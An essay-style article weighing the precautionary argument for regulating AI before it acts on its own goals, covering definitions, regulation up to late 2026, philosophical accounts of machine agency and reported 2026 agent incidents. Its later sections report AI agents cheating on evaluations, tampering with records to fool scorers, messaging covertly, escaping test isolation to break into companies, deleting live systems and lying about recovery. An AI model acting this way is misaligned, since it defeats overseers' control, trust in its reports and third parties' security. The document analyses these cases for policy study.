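# Must AI Be Regulated Before It Can Act on Its Own? The Argument from Precaution

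## The argument and what its words mean

The precautionary case for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) holds that legislatures should adopt binding rules before AI systems can act on goals of their own, even though nobody can prove that they ever will. A legislator can pass such rules now, on thin evidence, or wait until someone shows that AI acts on its own. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this choice the evidence dilemma. Rules made too early may entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. "Binding" here means that a public authority can compel a company to comply, so a pledge that the company is free to drop does not count.

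### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Unregulated exploitation of AI already threatens serious harm.
2. AI may come to act on goals of its own.
3. Rules made after that happens may come too late.
4. Uncertainty about whether it will happen is no reason to wait.

Therefore, binding rules must be in place before AI can act on its own.

Present harms can support regulation even if no AI system ever acts on a goal of its own. Criminals could still use AI for cyberattacks, and companies could still sell tools that make fake nude images of real people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports steep growth in both. But a legislature can respond to such harms after they occur, as the European Union did with sexual deepfakes. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation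 into the social network X over its Grok tool after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). An EU ban on AI systems that generate such images without consent took effect on 2 December. The people in the images had already suffered, which counts against the delay, but legislators had not lost the power to act in the meantime.

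The word "before" in the conclusion is justified only if AI may come to act on its own goals and rules made after it does may come too late. If AI never acts on its own goals, the law has no deadline to meet. If it does, but a legislature could still put things right afterwards, then AI acting on its own goals is one more reason to regulate on the usual schedule.

A rough inequality shows the dependence. Let *p* be the chance that AI comes to act on harmful goals of its own, *L* the damage if it does so with no rules in force, *r* the share of that damage that late rules could still prevent, and *C* the extra cost of regulating early. If early rules would prevent all the damage, they are worth having when

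*p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* > *C*

The left side is zero if *p* is 0 or *r* is 1. With invented values of 5 per cent for *p* and 1,000 for *L*, it is 40 if late rules could save a fifth of the loss, and 5 if they could save nine-tenths. An extra cost of 10 would then favour acting early in the first case and waiting in the second, though the chance of the bad event is the same in both. Public argument about AI tends to be about *p*, but how much of the loss late rules could save matters just as much.

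The argument includes a premise about uncertainty because nobody can reliably estimate *p*. This premise applies the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study in international law, classes AI's threat to human survival as a risk whose existence scientists dispute, and concludes that this threat could in theory require precautionary regulation. The study also notes that opponents cite the same uncertainty as a reason not to regulate. Whether the uncertainty favors regulation depends on which version of the principle is applied.

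The list also omits the premise that rules written in advance would work and have tolerable drawbacks. Without it, the argument does not show that AI must be regulated before it can act on its own, even if such AI is dangerous and later rules would come too late. For example, a statute aimed at the wrong systems could satisfy the conclusion without preventing any harm.

### The terms

An AI *model* is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as predictions or text. Developers usually produce one by training it on data rather than writing its instructions by hand. An AI *system* combines one or more models with other parts, such as a chat window or a content filter, so that people can use it. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Which models qualify changes as better ones appear, so anyone drafting rules for frontier models has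 to specify how an official would identify these models in two or three years.

An AI *agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. A chatbot asked about a trip returns advice, while an agent might search, compare prices, log in and pay. Researchers largely agree on this usage, but *Mind The Gap* (2026), a comparison of official definitions, found no widely adopted binding legal definition of agentic AI. The EU's AI Act does not define "agent", as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out, although its definition of an AI system, which refers to "varying levels of autonomy", is broad enough to cover agents. Some official definitions reserve "agentic" for levels 4 and 5 on a scale of autonomy. *Mind The Gap* objects that regulators who do this give a safe harbour to level 3 systems, which already plan and carry out actions over several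 steps.

"Acting on goals of its own" is harder to define because it could refer to either of two kinds of agency. A system has *behavioural agency* if its behaviour is goal-directed and self-directed, whether or not it experiences anything. *Full agency* requires having ends of one's own, acting for reasons, and perhaps being conscious or responsible. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish goal autonomy, which only the human user has, from solution autonomy, which the user grants to the agent. The user sets the goal and the agent works out the means. Solution autonomy already involves a good deal of behavioural agency, and Reed and colleagues observe that an agent with only this kind of autonomy can act in ways its user neither expected nor wanted, and can even break free of constraints that stand between it and the goal. Someone who thinks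 full agency is impossible for a machine can therefore still accept that an AI system may escape human direction, and that escape would make rules late whether or not the system had full agency.

*Unregulated exploitation* means the use of AI for profit or power, including to take advantage of people, without binding rules made specifically for AI. The definition is limited to rules made for AI because no AI company operates entirely outside the law. The Commission's investigation of X, for example, rested on the Digital Services Act, a law about online platforms. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump wrote in September 2026 that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Anyone who argues from present harm therefore has to show that general law leaves particular serious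 harms uncovered, rather than rely on the word "unregulated".

### What "in place" means

Rules can be said to be in place when a legislature has passed a law, when the duties in the law apply, or when an authority can enforce them. In the European Union these events lie years apart. The AI Act, the EU's general statute on AI, is dated 13 June 2024, and its duties for companies that provide general-purpose models began to apply in 2025. The Commission could not investigate those companies, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), and the Commission can also demand access to a model in order to evaluate it. An amendment postponed the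 duties for systems that the Act classes as high-risk to December 2027, or to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

Agents spread during that interval. In the Singapore document, Bengio and colleagues write that the deployment of agents increased sharply in 2025 and that the momentum continued into early 2026. So the European law came before agents spread, the duties on general-purpose models arrived at roughly the same time, and the power to fine came afterwards. People could agree on these dates and still disagree about whether Europe had its rules in place first. Enforcement probably matters most for the argument, since a duty that nobody can enforce is close to a pledge, though a company that knows fines are coming may prefer to comply early.

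"Before" is also ambiguous. It may mean before a company releases a system or before the company builds it. The think tank CFG argues that safety tests before release are useful but insufficient, because an agent may change in new surroundings until the original tests no longer apply. On that view, states should step in before developers create potentially dangerous systems.

### From Wiener to the autumn of 2026

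The worry about acting too late is much older than present technology. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the popular belief that machines can produce only what people put into them and must therefore stay open to human correction. His counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted its own strategy using the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer.

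Wiener reasoned that to stop a machine, people need both the means to stop it and the information that tells them when to do so. He compared lacking this information to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because the body gives no signal of its position. Operators of a machine that outpaces them have much the same problem: "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

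The machinery in the bottle factory has no goal of its own. It carries out a purpose that the owner chose badly. Wiener's remedy was to be quite sure that the purpose put into a machine is the one people really desire; he did not ask for legislation. The precautionary argument can use his account of how correction comes too late, which requires no theory of machine minds. He also thought that this sort of trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales. A legislature that needs two years to begin enforcing a statute looks like a slow controller, though Wiener did not make that comparison.

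The demand for law in advance came from Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla. On 15 July 2017 he told a meeting of US governors that AI was "the greatest risk we face as a civilization", as Fortune (2017) reported. In the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, he says that regulation normally follows a run of bad events, a public outcry and years of opposition from companies. Musk could accept that order for cars, aircraft, drugs and food, whose failures harm some people without threatening society as a whole. With AI he feared for civilisation itself, and so "By the time we are reactive with AI regulation it is too late." He also argued that a company that slows down alone loses to its rivals, so a regulator has to slow all of them together.

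GeekWire's *Elon Musk at NGA meeting* describes Musk's example, in which a human again sets the goal by telling an AI to maximise the value of a portfolio heavy in defence shares. The AI routes a passenger jet over a conflict zone and then tells the combatants that an enemy aircraft is overhead.

Musk's proposal was milder than the coverage suggested. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* (Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark, 2017) highlighted his overlooked remark that the new agency would first gain insight into the state of AI and make rules once it understood the situation. He was thus asking for an authority first and duties later, the reverse of the EU's order. Some AI researchers still objected, worried that regulation would be misguided, or would stifle innovation and give companies overseas an advantage.

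Two years later, in Computer Weekly's *Time to start thinking about AI regulation, says KuppingerCole*, the lawyer Karsten Kinast said it was too early to regulate AI, because people had neither a common definition nor enough understanding of it, but that it would be too late once truly self-learning AI existed. If he was right on both counts, the time to regulate lies somewhere in between, and he offered no good way to recognise it. "Self-learning" is a poor marker, since Wiener's checkers program already learned. In The Hastings Center's *Should Pandora’s Brain Be Regulated?*, the ethicist Jonathan Moreno wrote that once machines surpass human intelligence, "a recall may be beside the point". He proposed that developers assess the implications before each critical step in development, much as new drugs are reviewed before clinical trials, so his rule doesn't depend on choosing a date.

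By September 2026 the dispute had reached the leaders of the US Congress, after companies gave dire warnings about their own frontier models and the press reported in July that an OpenAI agent had hacked another platform by itself. House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that fears for humanity's survival were overstated, that companies could regulate themselves, and that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. Trump called the issue a "hoax". Roll Call reports that Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, rejected that word but wanted the industry to write its own rules first, some of which Congress might then make law, while Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wanted strong federal standards and independent testing from the start. Lawmakers in the United States and Britain had gone further and proposed bans on superintelligent AI (Perrigo 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent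 AI*). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), but none had reached the House floor.

In the autumn, Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies reached an accord. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), it is voluntary and mostly concerns measures such as internal and external safety audits. Musk signed it for his company xAI. In 2017 he had told the governors that competition would keep companies from slowing down unless a regulator made them.

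In December 2026 AI agents are widely used, but the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. AP reports that frontier models solve complex, multi-step problems independently and that some have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. States are passing their own laws in the meantime. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, opposes a federal proposal to override state rules for three years because "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). In November Democrats won majorities in both houses of the next Congress, and 56 per cent of respondents in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,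 2026) notes that more than two dozen House members from both parties have since joined a new caucus on AI safety. Lawmakers are circulating bills and drafts but do not agree on which ideas could pass, and Trump still resists anything that might hinder the industry.

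## Can a machine be an agent, and are any agents now?

The argument's second premise is false if no machine can have goals of its own, and some philosophers and biologists hold a view close to that. Others think that fairly ordinary software is already an agent in a thin sense, and that machines differ from animals and people only in degree. Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "agent", since a theory meant to explain why we blame people for what they do needs a stricter definition than one meant to predict what a chess program will do.

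Many philosophers start from human action and hold that a person is an agent because beliefs and desires cause and explain what the person does. The dispute over machines is about what, if anything, can take the place of those beliefs and desires.

### Accounts that admit machines

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher List uses companies to approach the question of whether machines can be agents. He defines an intentional agent as something that has states representing how things are and others encoding how it would like them to be, and that can act on its surroundings on the basis of both. The definition doesn't require feelings or a biological body, so a company might meet it.

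List argues that we have reason to read "Microsoft intends to increase profits" as a claim about the firm itself, not just as shorthand for what its managers intend. Economists explain what firms do by treating each firm as a single rational actor, and scholars of international relations do the same with states. If we cannot explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing a property to it, we have a provisional reason to think it really has that property. We believe in gravity for the same reason. The people who happen to be walking down a street fail this test, because giving the crowd a goal explains nothing more about what they do. Many robots and AI systems pass it, though List thinks some simpler ones, such as a robotic floor cleaner, may be better viewed as advanced tools.

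A sceptic may object that whether we need goals to explain a system's behaviour depends on what else we know about it. An engineer can explain a simple program from its code without mentioning a goal. Nobody can do that for a large language model, so people explain its behaviour by goals, which may show our ignorance rather than the machine's agency. But nobody can work out a person's next action from their neurons either, and few of us conclude that people have no goals.

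The other worry, about the comparison itself, seems to me harder to dismiss. A company has people in it, and they supply whatever understanding or shame it shows. So List's companies show that an entity can have goals distinct from those of its individual members, but not that something with no minds inside it can have goals at all. The comparison still offers a practical lesson, which is that legislatures tax, license and fine companies without first deciding whether a company truly wants anything.

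Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, holds that a machine can be an agent without having a mind. In 2004 he and Jeff Sanders proposed that a system counts as an agent if it interacts with its environment, can change its own state without an outside trigger, and can change the rules by which it does so. Floridi's 2023 article *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* applied this idea to language models, which in his view get results without understanding anything, much as a dishwasher cleans plates without doing what a person does at a sink. The criteria are loose, because whether a system changes its own rules depends on the level of detail at which it is examined. A learning program changes its strategy, but the code that does the learning stays fixed. Floridi and Sanders accept this and say that the purpose of an inquiry should determine the level of detail. If they are right that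 success at a task is no evidence of thought, a system's lack of thought does not show that it is harmless.

### Scoring a thermostat, a chatbot and a coding agent

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung describes a system's agency by its position on five dimensions rather than asking whether or not it is an agent. He does not assume that one can always say which of two systems is more of an agent.

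*Goal-directedness*, in the minimal sense, means that a system seeks some state in many kinds of situation and maintains it against disturbance. Dung borrows a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett: a system has a goal if ascribing the goal helps to predict, understand or control what it does. A chess engine passes this test, but a pocket calculator doesn't. At the high level, the system separately represents how valuable different outcomes are and which actions lead to them, then picks the action with the best expected value. A system that acts from habit has only learned which actions tend to bring good results.

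*Autonomy* requires at least that a system can set itself in motion. A high level also requires enough learning to develop goals its designer did not deliberately give it. *Efficacy* is the power to affect the world without a human intermediary. A system has none if a person must carry out its suggestions, a low level if it acts while a person supervises, and a high level if it acts on the physical world without help or monitoring. *Planning* requires at least having learned that one thing is useful for getting another, and a system has more of it the longer its plans are. *Intentionality* is acting for reasons. Dung thinks a system can do this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them. He assumes consciousness is unnecessary but admits this is controversial.

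We can apply these levels to a household thermostat, a chatbot that can only return text, and a coding agent of late 2026. The coding agent is a language model that can read files, write and run programs, and keep working until it marks the job as done.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Chatbot without tools | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal at most | Minimal | Minimal, probably high |
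| Autonomy | Minimal at most | None | Minimal, some signs of high |
| Efficacy | High, over one variable | None | Low by the letter |
| Planning | None | Minimal | High |
| Intentionality | None | Doubtful | Open |

Talking about what a thermostat "wants" lets us predict nothing that we couldn't predict from a description of its switch, even though holding a room at 20 degrees when somebody opens a window sounds like seeking and maintaining a state. The thermostat runs without prompting once installed, but it learns nothing. It scores oddly high on efficacy because Dung's top level requires only that a system act on the physical world with nobody watching, which a thermostat does.

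The chatbot is almost the reverse. It has learned a great deal, but it starts only when someone sends a message and affects the world only through the person who reads the reply. Dung gives ChatGPT as an example of a system that lacks even minimal autonomy. I credit it with minimal planning because he claims that systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its results, become sensitive to what is useful later.

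Medsker and Virmani (2026) report in *The accountability vacuum* that in December 2025 Amazon gave its coding agent Kiro a defect to fix in a cloud service. Kiro deleted the live environment and rebuilt it without asking anyone, causing a 13-hour outage. On a strict reading of Dung, Kiro has low efficacy, below the thermostat, because the environment it changed was software. That looks like a flaw in the wording of the dimension, since customers who lose a service for 13 hours will not much care whether the agent that caused the outage had a physical body.

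Some of the best evidence of goal-directedness in AI comes from July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI hacked another company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) quotes the written reasoning of one agent that was considering a trick to pass its test. The agent put its confidence in an existing method above 90 per cent, judged that the trick would help in less than 5 per cent of cases, guessed that it might ruin the attempt in more than 20 per cent, and decided against it. This is close to a textbook case of goal-directed control, in which an agent values an outcome, predicts how its actions will affect that outcome, and compares its options. It would settle whether the agent was goal-directed if a model's written reasoning accurately recorded how it arrives at its actions, but often it doesn't.

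The same caution applies to intentionality. Another agent noted that what it was doing lay outside its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The text gives a reason to stop, then reasons to continue, and concludes in favor of continuing. Critics of machine agency dispute whether the system has reflected on its reasons or has produced the kind of sentence people write when they do, so I would leave that cell open.

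### The case against machine agency

The biologist Johannes Jaeger and the philosophers Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros argue that present AI systems have no ends of their own because they are not alive in the relevant sense.

1. A system has ends of its own only if things can go well or badly for it.
2. Things can go well or badly for a system only if it must keep itself in existence by its own activity.
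3. Organisms must do this, and present machines need not.

Therefore, present machines have no ends of their own.

A bacterium falls apart if it stops taking in food, so food is good for it whatever anyone else thinks, but a language model stays unchanged on a disk whether its answers are good or bad. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran and Almendros argue that such a model is not the product of its own activity and does not generate its own norms or goals. Jaeger adds that an algorithm works within a problem somebody else has defined, whereas an organism has to identify its own problems.

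One can doubt the second premise. People have ends, such as finishing a novel or dying for a cause, that do not help them stay alive and may even endanger them. A defender will say that only a creature that already cared about staying alive could come to care about novels. That may be how ends arose in animals, but it would take a further argument to show that they can arise in no other way. The third premise could also stop being true. Somebody might build an AI agent that has to earn the money for its own computing or stop running. Jaeger could rightly reply that paying for computing is still very different from growing one's own parts.

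In the July episode, Wijk and colleagues found AI agents that ended their own runs to collect information for other agents, giving up any chance of passing their tests. No animal treats its own end so lightly, which fits the claim that nothing is at stake for these systems. Yet the same agents took part in breaking into a real company. If the biological view is right, the agents' goals were not their own in the way that hunger is a bacterium's own, but this gives no reason to expect such agents to lack goals or to pursue them weakly.

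John Searle objected that computers don't understand the symbols they manipulate. In his 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man understands nothing. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position, because programs manipulate symbols by their shape, and no amount of this adds up to grasping what the symbols mean, as minds do. On this view, if desires have to be about something, a program has none, though we can speak as if it did, as we might say that water "wants" to run downhill.

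Critics have answered that the whole room, rather than the man, understands Chinese, or that a robot with cameras would connect its symbols to things. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rulebook and still know no Chinese, and that cameras only deliver more symbols. The debate has continued for more than forty years. The conclusion Searle drew from his argument matters more here. In a 2014 essay for the *New York Review of Books*, he wrote that superintelligent computers rising up by themselves are no real danger, because machines without consciousness have no motives to act on.

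This last step fails even if the earlier steps hold. The man in the room sends out sentences, and somebody outside may act on them. If the room were connected to a bank's computers, it could move money. Searle's argument would show that the room did not mean to move the money. To show that the room could not move it, he would need the premise that symbol manipulation without understanding never produces long, effective and unwelcome sequences of action, and that premise is false.

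Carissa Véliz instead argues, in *Moral Zombies* (2021), that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they cannot feel. On her view, someone who has never felt pain doesn't fully grasp why causing it is wrong, and so can't be morally autonomous or answer for what they do. List disagrees, since he thinks a company can bear responsibility even though the company itself feels nothing. Véliz's defenders can reply that a company contains people who feel, though its procedures may also respond to moral reasons that no single member has weighed, which supports List. I find Véliz more persuasive about present AI systems, because it is strange to hold a system to account if it cannot suffer a penalty. But her thesis is about who is to blame after harm has occurred. By her own description, a moral zombie behaves just as a moral agent would, so it could presumably behave as a bad one would too.

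### Which kind of agency the case for regulation needs

None of these denials rules out behavioural agency. Jaeger and Searle can grant that a system pursues a target over many steps, gets round obstacles and does damage on the way, and still hold that it has no ends or no understanding. To show that a system may be dangerous, it is enough to show that it can cause harm, that it tends to keep going when it meets resistance, and that people cannot reliably stop it in time. Defenders of the precautionary argument would be wise not to claim full agency, since saying that machines "want" things invites an objection that has no bearing on the danger.

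Full agents usually have goals that last. A person who wants power will still want it tomorrow, in another job. A system that only pursues its current task will stop when the task ends, and correcting the task may correct the problem. It therefore matters whether a system's goals persist and carry over from one task to another, but researchers can investigate this by studying its behaviour, without deciding whether it is conscious.

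Full agency matters for other questions: whether a system can deserve blame, whether it could hold legal rights, and whether we might wrong it. The possibility of wronging it raises a separate precautionary argument. List tentatively defends limited legal personhood for some AI systems, similar to that of companies. He thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to act as moral agents, or if some arrangement transfers liability to a party that can bear it.

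Medsker and Virmani think this way of talking is harmful. Engineers call a system autonomous when it runs without a prompt at each step. In the Kantian tradition, a person is autonomous if they can live by principles they have reflectively endorsed. Medsker and Virmani argue that when a company moves from the engineers' meaning to Kant's, it explains what its system did as "autonomous behaviour", and nobody asks who gave the system its permissions. Air Canada tried this openly after its chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about bereavement fares. The airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" for which it had no responsibility. The tribunal disagreed and awarded the customer C$812.

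The Kiro outage fits Medsker and Virmani's worry less neatly than they suggest. Amazon attributed it to user error because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. The company did blame a human, as they recommend, but by their standards it blamed the wrong one, since the engineer had no way to interrupt the deletion. Avoiding the word "agent" would not have helped that engineer. Medsker and Virmani also make two claims that are in tension. They write that what looks like a system's decision always turns out to be the working out of objectives and limits that people chose, but also that the system's actions emerge from training data, design and live inputs in ways that no individual fully controls. If the second claim is true, tracing an action back to human choices will often lead to people who neither intended nor foresaw it.

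There is reason to attach duties in advance to the people who make and operate the software, and doing so is compatible with calling it an agent. We say that a dog bit the postman and still hold its owner liable. The critics are right that a company may try to use the word "agent" to avoid responsibility, but a legislature can prevent this by stating that a system's autonomy is no defence for its maker or operator.

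### What systems do now

METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, tracks progress by the length of tasks that models can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 they estimated this length at about 50 minutes for the best model and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026 they estimated it at about 14 and a half hours for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The margin of error was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because they were running out of tasks hard enough to test the model.

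The number measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs. In Dung's terms, it is evidence about planning but only weak evidence about where a system's goals come from. By the summer of 2026, METR had trouble producing it at all. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often that the evaluators could not confidently assess its abilities.

Cheating bears on whether a model is an agent, because a cheat pursues a result while ignoring the limits that came with it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as taking a shortcut to a goal through an action that is out of scope or against the rules. It looked for this in hacking exercises, where a model has to find a hidden string of characters inside a simulated network. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it examined tried to cheat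 some of the time. When staff asked the models about it afterwards, they did not reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of cases. In one exercise, which a setup error had made impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems and set off a security alert.

AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and infers that training methods shape the behaviour considerably. Figures published in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan support this inference. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that, across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, compared with 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such large differences between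 models on sale at the same time make it very unlikely that cheating is an unavoidable by-product of being able to plan.

An agent that rarely cheats can still be likely to cheat eventually if it has many chances. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying that agents meet such chances many times a day in ordinary work. If an agent cheats with probability *q* at each chance, and the chances are independent, the probability that it cheats at least once in *n* chances is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *n* at 100, that is about 55 per cent if *q* is 0.8 per cent, and over 98 per cent if *q* is 4.1 per cent. The assumptions are crude, since Gray Swan's scenarios may elicit cheating more often than ordinary work does. But a company that runs thousands of agents should expect some cheating even from the best of them.

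METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases outside the laboratory in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention, 25 of which also involved deception. The list shows that such incidents can happen, but not how often they do. Medsker and Virmani recount a well-known case from 2025, in which Jason Lemkin told a coding agent from the company Replit not to touch his live data. The agent deleted a database with records of more than 1,200 executives, then falsely told him that he could not restore it.

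### The breaches of 2026

The most serious cases became public in the summer of 2026. All of them occurred in tests where companies gave their models hacking exercises with some of the usual safeguards turned off.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a very hard set of such exercises that the company ran in July. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet, but they found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal service, got online, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Wijk and colleagues, two of them from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. The break-in began around 10 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about the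 agents on 19 July. By then, the agents had also gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters.

Many of the exercises could not be solved as set. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents soon got the right answer by cheating. But they had read that a scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer, including tampering with the records of their own actions. They broke into Hugging Face hoping to find clues, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

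OpenAI named four patterns behind the behaviour: cheating for reward, persistence at tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents taking on goals from one another. It called the episode a "warning shot" and said that highly capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed." That phrase might interest Medsker and Virmani, but the same document shows that many human decisions made the attack possible, even though no human directed it. The company had not run its monitoring on these tests, although that monitoring would have caught the activity more than a day before the breach. One internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the warning did not reach those who dealt with a related security problem in July. Training had also rewarded some of the more elaborate cheating.

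Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The company later found a fourth case, from January. In all four, testers had told the model that it had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database.

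Anthropic first described these events as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it has since withdrawn that reading. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and altered the evidence. When the evidence made it clearer that the outside world was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behavior as biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted the evidence in whichever way let it continue, and as recklessness. It reports no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, coordination between agents, or attempts to escape oversight.

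Meta followed on 5 August. According to a letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026), Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an organisation that Meta has not named, during a test by the outside firm Irregular, which had mistakenly left internet access open. Meta said it would publish more after investigating, but had not done so by mid-September, when the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* reviewed the companies' responses. According to a news report quoted by Willison (2026), Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May during another of Irregular's tests.

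### Forbidden means or ends of their own?

On one reading of these events, people supplied the goal and the agents pursued it by forbidden means. Reed and colleagues would call that solution autonomy gone badly wrong. On another reading, the events are the first appearance of goals that nobody assigned.

The readings predict different behavior. An agent that cares only about its task should put its effort into what raises its score, stop once that score is secure, and have no interest in anyone else's exercise. An agent with ends of its own should sometimes pursue them even when doing so lowers its score.

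Anthropic's cases fit the task reading fairly well. Each run involved a single model that kept working on its assigned exercise, and an internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic adds that this may have been luck, since the model continued in most reruns. The motives at OpenAI also look mostly task-bound. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, and it labelled 97 as showing an interest in the scorer, though they did not have time to check the labels closely. The tampering with records also suggests task-bound motives, because in the cases they saw it targeted the automated scorer rather than a person.

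Other behaviour at OpenAI is harder to explain by the agents' assigned tasks. Agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own exercises. One agent whose run was nearly over wrote up its findings for a newcomer, so the project it had started continued after its run ended. Some agents wrote about helping the "collective", and some, as mentioned, gave up their runs for it. One agent with a large budget left hesitated to give up its run, but others persuaded it.

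This looks like altruism, and Wijk and colleagues use that word. But the agents that gave themselves up in their clearest examples already thought the scorer would disqualify them, or had nearly used up their budgets, so they believed they had little to lose. The agent that estimated the odds of its trick, and found it still had a good chance of passing, protected its own score and withdrew. The most striking evidence for separate ends therefore comes from agents for which the assigned goal had mostly stopped mattering, and I think it is weaker than it first appears.

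According to OpenAI, some models had learned to cooperate in training designed for cooperation, and they carried the habit into settings where it was not the aim. Agents also tended to treat messages from other agents as instructions. One stopped because it judged an action unauthorised, then went ahead after reading "GO" on the board. A goal acquired this way does not come from the user or, in any strong sense, from the agent. It still makes the agent more autonomous on Dung's account, because the designer did not deliberately give the agent that goal. This does not imply that the agent feels or understands anything.

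All this depends heavily on what the agents wrote while they worked. AISI found that models often cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning, and Anthropic regrets having inferred Claude's beliefs from what Claude said about them. Tests in which researchers change the circumstances and observe the model's actions, such as Anthropic's reruns, provide better evidence, though models that notice they are being tested complicate these too. If agents pursued the same unassigned aim across unrelated tasks, including easy ones where cheating gains nothing, that would be a stronger sign of separate ends, but neither company has reported this.

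How far the second premise has already come true therefore depends on what "goals of its own" means. If the phrase covers any harmful aim that an agent adopts while pursuing an assigned one, then AI has already acted on such goals, and the chance *p* in the earlier inequality is no longer in doubt, at least for damage on this scale. If it covers only lasting goals that a system keeps from task to task and pursues against the people who run it, the breaches of 2026 are slight evidence of such goals, and *p* is about as uncertain as it was before.

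## How the unregulated use of AI produces harm

The argument's first premise is that unregulated exploitation of AI already threatens serious harm. A company or state can use AI on people, keep the benefits and leave others with the harm, even if the AI has no goals. Exploitation can also lead towards agency, because customers pay for AI that needs less supervision and companies compete to sell it, sometimes before they can vouch for what it will do.

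### Harm without agency

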